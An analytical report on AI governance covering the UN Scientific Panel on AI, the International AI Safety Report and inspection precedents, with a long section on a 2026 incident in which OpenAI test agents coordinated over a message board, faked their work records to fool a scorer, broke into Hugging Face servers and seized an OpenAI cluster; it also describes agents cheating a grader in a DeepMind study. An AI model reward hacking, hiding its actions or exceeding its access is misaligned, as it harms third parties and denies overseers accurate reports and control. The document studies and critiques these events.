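By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, and ElBaradei reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix was less definite, telling the Council that Iraq's failure to account for some of its old chemical and biological material neither proved that the material existed nor ruled it out. His team was also overseeing the destruction of one type of Iraqi missile that it had found to exceed the permitted range. He asked for more months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the United States and its allies invaded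 two days later.

The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The inspectors' findings had been much closer to the truth than the intelligence. Blix later said that he too had suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, so his success had little to do with better intuition. His team could check claims against buildings and objects, while some of the intelligence came from people the Americans had never questioned themselves.

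A body that hears one state accuse another of training a dangerous AI model could use the same approach, asking for the original evidence and sending it to people who know how to spot a forgery instead of judging a presentation in the Council chamber. It would also need access to the data centre before anyone acted on the accusation.

However, a search that finds nothing would be much less informative for AI than for nuclear programmes. In an example with invented numbers, a secret programme is 60% likely before the search. If inspectors would find a real nuclear programme 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 23%. If they would find a hidden copy of an AI model only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 59%.

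Iraq was also a weak state under the threat of invasion. The United States and China are nuclear powers with vetoes in the Security Council, so nobody can force either of them to let inspectors in. Each would admit them only if it thought inspections served its interests.

### Countries without their own testers

Most states could not use deep access to a frontier model even if they had it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, a sum many governments would struggle to match for AI testing.

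Pooled testing would help with much of this. Small countries already rely on the IAEA and the OPCW for inspections they couldn't carry out themselves, and a good test of an AI system's hacking ability doesn't need to be repeated by every country. The institutes' joint exercise in ten languages also shows that countries can contribute something other than money. Kenya's participation, for example, is useful because testing in Kiswahili requires people who can judge whether an answer in that language is dangerous.

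Local people can easily spot some mistakes that outsiders would miss. The Panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A laboratory in London could test a model's hacking skills for the whole world and still miss that error. The Panel also gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch.

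Pooling doesn't solve the problem of access, though. A shared laboratory that can only send queries to a closed model will know less about it than the six METR employees at Anthropic, no matter how many countries fund the laboratory. And a government that only receives the laboratory's summary has to trust the laboratory much as it now has to trust the company. The government could reduce that dependence by sending some of its own technical staff to work at the laboratory, where they could read the transcripts and learn to run the tests.

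## How scientific panels turn research into agreed findings

A scientific panel reads the research on AI for governments that don't have the staff to do it themselves. It collects existing studies, judges how reliable they are, and agrees on a text that governments with very different interests can use. The UN created one such panel, and a separate group of experts writes the International AI Safety Report. Neither group runs its own tests, so their findings can't be much better than the research that evaluators and companies make available.

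### How the UN chose 40 experts

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 panel members for the Assembly to appoint. He had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and genders, and consider government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments.

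The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* about the Panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Assembly appointed everyone on Guterres's list in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

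Governments voted on a complete list with one name for each seat, so the real selection took place inside the UN system. The Inquirer reports that a US representative objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. The objection has some basis because, although the criteria were public, the resolution doesn't require the Secretary-General to explain why one candidate got a seat and another didn't.

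Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures current. But the resolution doesn't specify who examines the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion. These gaps matter because some members work for AI companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists among the members Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

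The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three people with industry ties in each working group. These limits would have made the Panel look more independent, but they would also have deprived it of members who know how companies build AI systems. The Panel could instead keep those members, publish everyone's interests, and require members to leave the room when the others discuss their employer.

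### How the Panel writes a report

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. An early draft of the resolution, quoted by the business group ICC (2025), provided for an expert committee and an advisory committee. It would have let the Secretary-General appoint the expert committee's chairs. The final text provides for a single body that elects its own leaders. In March 2026 the members chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

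The Panel must give the UN one summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. It can also publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary, as it did in September on the Hugging Face break-in. The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The resolution doesn't specify how the AI Panel's 40 members should settle disagreements. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member governments sets the rules of procedure. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the AI Panel negotiations, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague text instead. He says his side wanted governments to have some say in guiding the Panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

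The Panel therefore had to invent its procedures while it wrote. Bengio described them to the General Assembly in June, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent* (2026). The members divided into seven working groups: AI science; uses in society; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Anyone on the Panel could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. A small editorial group, with volunteers from every working group, made the urgent decisions.

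The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person for three days in Madrid, held more than 60 online meetings and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, four months after its first session. The report shows signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but a later chapter gives the year as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The report also says that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser surged by 1,000%, when they rose from between 20 and 30 to 423, an increase of at least 1,300%. These errors don't affect the findings about danger, but a thorough outside review would probably have caught them. The Panel mentions no such review in its account of the process, and says that it will consult external experts more widely later.

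### Broad agreement and neutral advice

According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". This prevents one member from blocking a finding that the other 39 accept, but readers can't tell whether 39 members or 25 support a particular sentence.

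Ressa told the General Assembly that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that 40 scientists who have to agree will move towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the disclaimer. If members can sign a report without accepting every point, it may include warnings that some of them consider too strong. The report is probably closer to the Panel's average view than to a minimum that all 40 accept.

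The Panel also describes its mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and it does this in a few places. For example, it compares a US study that found a relative decline in employment of about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions change how AI affects jobs. That may be right, but the studies also used different data and methods, which could explain some of the gap.

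There is no comparable passage on loss of control, where readers would most like to know how the members differ. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asks the Panel to publish competing views, explain what counts as consensus and state its confidence in each finding. These are good suggestions, because a government can use a warning that 30 of 40 experts accept if it also knows that the other ten do not.

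The annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel can tell governments that officials mainly see the test data developers choose to share, because this bears on decisions about regulation. It isn't supposed to recommend a law requiring developers to share the rest.

The Panel doesn't always keep to this. It states in its report that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and argues against banning all access to generative AI for children. The distinction is hard to maintain, since saying that nobody can check a dangerous product comes very close to advising that somebody should. Governments also want different things from the Panel. In June, Uruguay asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". The EU asked how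 the Panel would communicate the need for a response without overstepping its mandate.

### What the Preliminary Report concluded about danger

The Panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that they already do. This means nobody can show in advance that an agent will obey, but it doesn't establish that disobedience is common. There is no scientific guarantee that a plane will land safely either, but airlines know roughly how often planes crash. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often agents disobey in ordinary use.

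The Panel words its second major conclusion in two ways. In the executive summary, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the governance chapter they "remain underdeveloped". The first wording suggests that no reliable method exists, while the second leaves room for methods that work to some extent. Diplomats can therefore quote the summary to argue for strict rules or the chapter to argue against them.

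According to the Panel, adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not necessarily improve the outcome. It suggests assigning people to tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, need ethical judgement or can't yet be checked automatically. It also warns that tests of a single agent can't detect dangers that arise when many agents interact.

The Panel concluded that evaluation methods are underdeveloped and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". It thinks assessors should examine the whole system in use, including the model's tools, users and surroundings.

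The evidence behind these conclusions varies in quality. The detailed chapter cites a single source, a 2024 review of AI deception, for its statement that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. That review is older than most of the agents governments now worry about. Anthropic's own reports provide some of the most striking evidence on hacking, such as a model's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Firefox figures are more independent because they come from Mozilla, which makes the browser.

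The co-chairs went further than the report when they presented it. In a UN press release (2026), Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. Whether a risk is too high depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits, and no study can settle that. Bengio said science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. His statement is closer to the report's wording and, like the report, gives no probability.

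### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions in some areas, including the use of AI by terrorists or other non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons. It says studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. But it considers the extent of the risk poorly understood, along with the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

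The first of those statements is stronger than the best public evidence supports. The trial of 153 novices described earlier found no clear gain from AI on the core laboratory tasks. The Panel's uncertainty about the size of the risk is easier to defend, because it would be unethical to run the experiment that could settle the question, which would require volunteers to try to start a pandemic.

The Panel is also unsure what works against AI dangers. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Some instruments have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs. Ministers therefore can't learn from the report which rule would reduce the danger most.

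### The military exclusion

The UN General Assembly limited the resolution to non-military AI in its opening paragraphs and didn't define "military". Excluding military AI probably helped the resolution pass without a vote, since no army had to accept UN scientists studying its weapons.

The Panel has interpreted the limit broadly. It excludes autonomous weapons and other military AI, as well as chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can therefore study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same chatbot would help an army's laboratory. Helping the army could well be worse, because a state can supply the trained staff and equipment that a beginner lacks.

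The boundary is even less clear in hacking. The Panel discusses attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, which both criminals and armies carry out. A flaw in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, is as useful to a thief as to a military intelligence service. The Panel can report that a model finds such flaws, but it could not examine what a state at war might do with them.

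This leaves the Security Council without scientific advice from the Panel on the uses of AI closest to its job, including target selection, nuclear early warning and state cyberattacks. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons covers part of the field, but it is a forum for negotiation between governments and doesn't publish independent scientific assessments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has its own scientific advisers, who can look at AI and chemical weapons. The gap is bigger for biological weapons because the treaty that bans them has no inspectorate.

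The Council can still invite Bengio, as it has done twice, but he speaks there as an individual. Otherwise it relies on what governments choose to tell it, which worked badly over Iraq. It could also appoint its own experts, since Article 29 of the UN Charter allows it to create subsidiary bodies, and it has often used expert panels to monitor sanctions. But a panel on military AI would need the cooperation of the permanent members, which include the countries with the most to hide.

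### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out five months before the Panel's report. Bengio also chairs this report, but its design is quite different from the Panel's.

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | More than 30 writers led by one chair |
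| Role of governments | Vote on the members | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts |
| Role of AI companies | Some members work for them | Comment on drafts |
| Final say on the text | The members, by broad consensus | The writing team, led by the chair |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
| Time from first work to latest report | Four months | About a year |
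| Administrative support | UN digital office, with staff from other UN bodies | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute that Bengio founded |

The safety report took longer than the 40-member committee's work, even though a small team with one person in charge wrote it. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic then read a combined draft. The writers could reject any of their comments. How long a report takes therefore seems to depend more on how many people check it than on who has the final say.

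The governments' nominees gave only technical feedback, which protects the writers from political pressure. Readers still have to trust the British institute that helped to run the project, and they have to rely on the chair's judgement more than they would with a committee. The disclaimer is even looser than the Panel's, because the report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular author, or even of Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

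The UN Panel has a stronger political position than the safety report. Member states agreed to create it without a vote, and all 193 can hear its findings at the Global Dialogue, including countries that are not invited to AI summits. The safety report's advisers came from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. The United States also voted against the Panel's appointment, so neither report has the backing of the country whose companies build most of the leading models.

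Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the summaries harder for them to disown later. But Oweke puts a full cycle of climate reports at six to seven years. On that schedule, work on an AI report published in 2026 would have started before ChatGPT existed.

The two AI reports are less independent than they look. Bengio worked on both, as did Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the Panel and are senior advisers to the safety report. The Panel also cites the safety report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two separate findings.

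The Panel describes misuse of biology as poorly understood, but the safety report is more specific. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This doesn't prove that the models were dangerous, but it shows that companies with much better access to them were unwilling to assume they were safe.

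### Criticisms and replies

Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published the most detailed criticism of the Preliminary Report a week after its release. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the group was unlikely to want it to fail. They argue that the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophe, and too little to the harms existing systems already cause. They suspect this reflects the research interests of the Panel's best-known members.

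The criticism that the Panel overemphasizes catastrophe is truer of its publicity than of its report. Only two of the eight parts of the main evidence chapter deal mostly with testing and controlling advanced systems. The others cover subjects such as the concentration of AI in a few companies, neglected languages, misinformation and children's rights. But the critics are right that the Panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics, so nobody can check whether it ranked catastrophe where it did because of the evidence.

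They also object that the Panel warns against relying on developers' tests and then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The Panel often has no alternative, because outsiders can't test a model that a company has kept to itself. The Panel could still label each claim by its source, so readers know when a company is describing its own product.

The Panel's funding is another concern. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which was founded with technology wealth, gave money or in-kind support for its work. Spain also helped lead the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the first in-person meeting, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. None of this shows that a donor influenced the text. Members have promised as UN experts not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the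 UN says it neither reviews nor approves their findings. But the report does not disclose the amounts given or any conditions attached, which would be easy to publish.

Other critics might call the Panel too cautious. Ressa partly concedes this in the remark about the floor, and a warning that AI "may" lead to catastrophe is a weak claim. The reply is that the Panel reports what the research supports, and stronger language would not improve the research. Numbers or confidence ratings would help more than stronger language, because later evidence could then show whether the Panel had been too worried or not worried enough.

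The UN says that the Panel does not duplicate existing bodies, because no other is permanent, global and purely scientific. Its audience is more distinctive than its findings. Much of what the Panel says about control and testing was already in the safety report, which had narrowed its own scope partly to avoid overlap. But a country with no part in the AI summits may prefer to get the same information from a body it helped create.

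The bias towards published, English-language research is harder to address, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI admits it. Evidence about the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. The Panel warns that policies based on this evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. The bias also affects judgements of danger, because models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Tests in English can therefore make a model look safer than it is in those languages. Having members from 37 countries helps the Panel notice such gaps, but its mandate doesn't let it commission the missing studies.

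The Chinese assessment from Fudan University, which gives the view of one university and not of the Chinese government, is much more favorable than the Swedish one. It praises the Panel for replacing a contest of opinions with shared evidence, and for treating developing countries as participants in governance rather than just recipients of technology. It considers the role of Northern donors a realistic form of cooperation, provided that poorer countries also share in governance. It suggests that future work cover public computing power, independent testing, common incident reporting and the effects of export controls on chips.

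Developing countries' statements to the General Assembly in June, before the report came out, were also mostly about access. According to UN Transcripts, the Group of 77 and China asked about financing, technology transfer and intellectual property barriers, but not about loss of control. The Arab Group stressed each state's right to set its own AI policy, and the Caribbean states talked about using drones to assess damage from climate disasters. These priorities help explain why the Panel covers so many topics. A report confined to dangerous AI would have had room to examine the evidence properly, but it would have contained little of what many of the governments that created the Panel had asked for.

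## How the UN Panel assessed the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, deals only with the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, whereas its Preliminary Report covered subjects from jobs to children's rights. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, earlier research, and an outside investigation that OpenAI had invited.

### What happened between May and July

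In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next.

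Some tasks were accidentally impossible because no attack could succeed through the flaw the agent had to use. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. From 8 July they used an internal software tool as a message board, and in less than a week about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others, and no human directed the agents' individual steps.

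Within hours the agents could work out the hidden code without doing the task. But they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had got by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fake an honest solution, including tampering with their own records. On 11 July this grew into an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. They ran code on dozens of servers and took full control of one, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

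As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to beat, so the agents could have submitted the code on the first night and passed.

Early on 12 July, most of the agents suddenly stopped, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents in a separate test then found keys that the first group had left behind and took administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster, which set off an alarm on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that they no longer worked.

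According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in its research environment in May, before the attack.

### What the Panel concluded and what it left out

The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, and it's debatable whether the July incident qualifies. Nobody had directed the agents towards Hugging Face, and OpenAI's network restrictions had failed to constrain them. But before 19 July nobody at OpenAI seems to have tried to stop the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Even after that, OpenAI may not have been able to stop its models reliably, since it confirmed their involvement on 20 July and still found a version of one running on 29 July.

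In its online summary of the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and counts it among "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

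The Panel warned that stopping these agents proves little about controlling more capable ones. It also pointed out that AI failures cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This second point gets less attention but is probably more useful to diplomats, because an international body could address it by collecting incident reports.

The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in her own name, writing that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). She was describing how worried she was, and the investigation contains no measurement that could produce such a figure.

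Even a much simpler number, the share of agents that misbehaved, is hard to get from this incident because it depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But many of the others may never have come across the message board, and by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of the agents then using it had joined the attack.

The wording of the brief is more measured than the publicity around it. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the Panel says that the agents pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned". In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel warns that training can lead agents to adopt "goals of their own", and that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The phrase "goals of their own" makes it sound as if the agents had wishes, but a goal that nobody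 assigned can be a side effect of a badly designed score.

The release also quotes a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, who says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". This is a mild recommendation, and the brief itself makes none. Press coverage made the wording stronger still. The Panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" an issue of collective security, and not only of how companies run themselves. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* presented this as a demand that people no longer treat AI safety merely as a corporate matter.

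### The evidence for the three conditions

The Panel's argument depends on Bengio's three conditions: a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment. The evidence for a misaligned goal comes mostly from the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. An agent that had merely misunderstood its task would have had no reason to disguise its actions.

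The tests clearly pushed many agents into the attack, but not every agent took part. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong points to one that refused after describing another agent's activity as malicious in its reasoning.

The agents got in, so nobody disputes that they had the capability, but it partly belonged to the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give information to the others, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A company that tested the same model one agent at a time would have underestimated it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. No outside tester could have bought access to it.

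According to the Panel, the test environment's network isolation, handling of login details, monitoring and response to alerts all failed. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the investigators did not check the report. Detection was also only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings it did receive.

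If the attack needed all three conditions, removing any one of them would have prevented it. The environment was the easiest to remove. OpenAI could have separated the agents properly, or stopped the tests after the first alerts, without knowing anything about the agents' goals. This is a good reason to think the July attack was avoidable.

The Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about basic cybersecurity. It worries more deeply that capability and environment are not independent, since a barrier that holds one agent may not hold a more capable one that can understand it and plan around it. That is plausible, but the July incident is weak evidence for it, because getting past poor security is little indication of how the agents would have done against good security. The break-ins at the British institute's hardened Zero Energy network are somewhat better evidence, though a badly configured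 router helped the models there, and the results came out after the brief.

### A misaligned goal or a badly designed test

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the whole vocabulary of “misaligned” and “rogue” agents. They argue that a model's outputs result from people's decisions, and that the incident was a series of ordinary operational failures for which OpenAI is accountable. They think an investigation that starts from the model's behaviour risks giving the company a defence. They were mainly addressing the American officials investigating OpenAI, including the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, but the argument also applies to the Panel's brief.

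They are right about accountability. A company that ignores alarms at a chemical plant is still to blame, however complicated the chemistry. But they go too far in treating misalignment as a rival explanation. The Panel's definition requires only that a system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with what its users intended. A system can meet that definition without having intentions of its own, even if it is entirely a product of human decisions. A company can therefore train a misaligned model and also be negligent about security.

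A better objection is that OpenAI asked models to hack, gave some of them tasks with no solution, scored them on the result, and then relaxed the safeguards. On this view, hacking was the predictable response to a bad test. One way to check is to see if agents behave similarly in a different test.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a similar experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind. They gave 100 agents a set of unsolved mathematical problems and an official message board, and prohibited them from fooling the grader. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat, which quickly spread to others. The cheating began when agents reached harder problems, much as it did at OpenAI. A second group of agents checked the fraudulent proofs, warned the rest and organised boycotts.

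That study did not involve hacking, so a badly designed hacking test can't explain the cheating. It supports the claim that agents under pressure to score well will cheat. Its agents did not attack another company, though, so it does not show how often agents would break into someone else's computers to cheat.

The second comparison comes from a German wiki for programmers. Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website* reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits there, beginning in May, in which OpenAI agents apparently shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. The researchers inferred the connection to OpenAI partly from the agents' names, about half of which suggested a link to the company. OpenAI disputed that any of the activity was hacking. If the researchers are right about who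 wrote the edits, the behaviour also occurred outside ExploitGym.

The agents' motive, to pass a test, also looks narrower than some headlines suggest. In July the usual explanation was that they wanted the answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). With more evidence, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

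Even the agents' "sacrifices" for the group partly fit this explanation. Some of the agents that took risks had already seen the hidden code and had assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would fail them for it, so they had less to lose.

This kind of behaviour is known to arise from training. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring process itself (reward tampering). The Panel's brief covers both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers a related explanation, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that worked in training and pursues it where it no longer fits. No published evidence shows which of these explanations applies to the OpenAI agents.

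OpenAI mostly agrees with the Panel about what went wrong, although it was not responding to the brief. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw a security issue and later understood that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

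Nguyen and colleagues would call this convenient for OpenAI, since it moves attention from managers to models. But OpenAI also published the warnings it had missed, which does not help its legal defence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blames both the model and the company's supervision. The evidence fits that view best, because poor tests and poor security explain why the agents could reach Hugging Face but not why so many of them hid what they had done.

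### How much of the evidence OpenAI controlled

Hugging Face's records are the only major evidence about the attack that OpenAI did not hold. They show what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers but not why they did it. Almost all the evidence about the agents' reasoning, and therefore about their goals, came from OpenAI.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI decided which questions and dates they would cover. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response to the attack were out of scope, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

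The outside investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge, as investigators rarely do in writing, that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness is a reason to trust them, but a court-appointed investigator would not have to worry about future invitations.

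The transcripts were so long that the team had AI agents read most of them. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones, the team noticed no cases of Sol lying about what it found, but was not confident that it would have detected one. Other models could have repeated part of the analysis as a check. The message counts are fairly reliable because anyone with the files can recount them, but the investigators' judgements about why hundreds of agents acted as they did are harder to verify.

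These limits matter most for the Panel's most serious claim, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety rules. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had trained the models, so for this incident the claim rests on OpenAI's own account, with support from laboratory studies of other models. A full investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether OpenAI's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

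Citing several documents gave the Panel only limited protection against missing information. Nguyen and colleagues trace nearly all public knowledge of the incident to four sources: OpenAI's report, a talk by OpenAI staff, the METR and Redwood investigation, and Hugging Face's account. Two of these came from OpenAI, and a third depended on OpenAI's files. The Panel could not have learned about anything that all four omitted.

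One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wants companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. After a plane crash, the board can demand records and publish its findings without the airline's approval. The Panel reviewed aviation, among other fields, for possible lessons, and AI compares poorly with aviation on investigators' powers.

### From the first warning to the brief

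Nguyen and colleagues assembled most of the dates before August from OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds forbidden internet access, but shuts nothing down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have administrator control of an internal tool |
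| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial fixes |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | An alarm leads OpenAI to discover its own role |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 29 July | The outside investigators arrive; OpenAI finds a version of a model still running |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff present a reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference |
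| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief |

The Panel published its brief quickly, 62 days after OpenAI's first disclosure and 26 days after the two reports. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages. International aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final one within a year if possible, but aviation investigators can start by examining the wreckage, while the Panel had to wait for the companies. The brief came out two days before the Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei, so delegates had time to read it.

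The worst delay was the 51 days between OpenAI's first recorded warning and Hugging Face's disclosure, when the public knew nothing. A faster Panel could not have shortened it, but a duty to report serious warnings might have, if OpenAI's staff had recognised how serious the warnings were.

To publish quickly, the Panel released an "advance unedited version". It promised to post updated versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available, which is good practice because readers can see what has changed. On 30 September, the original was still the current version.

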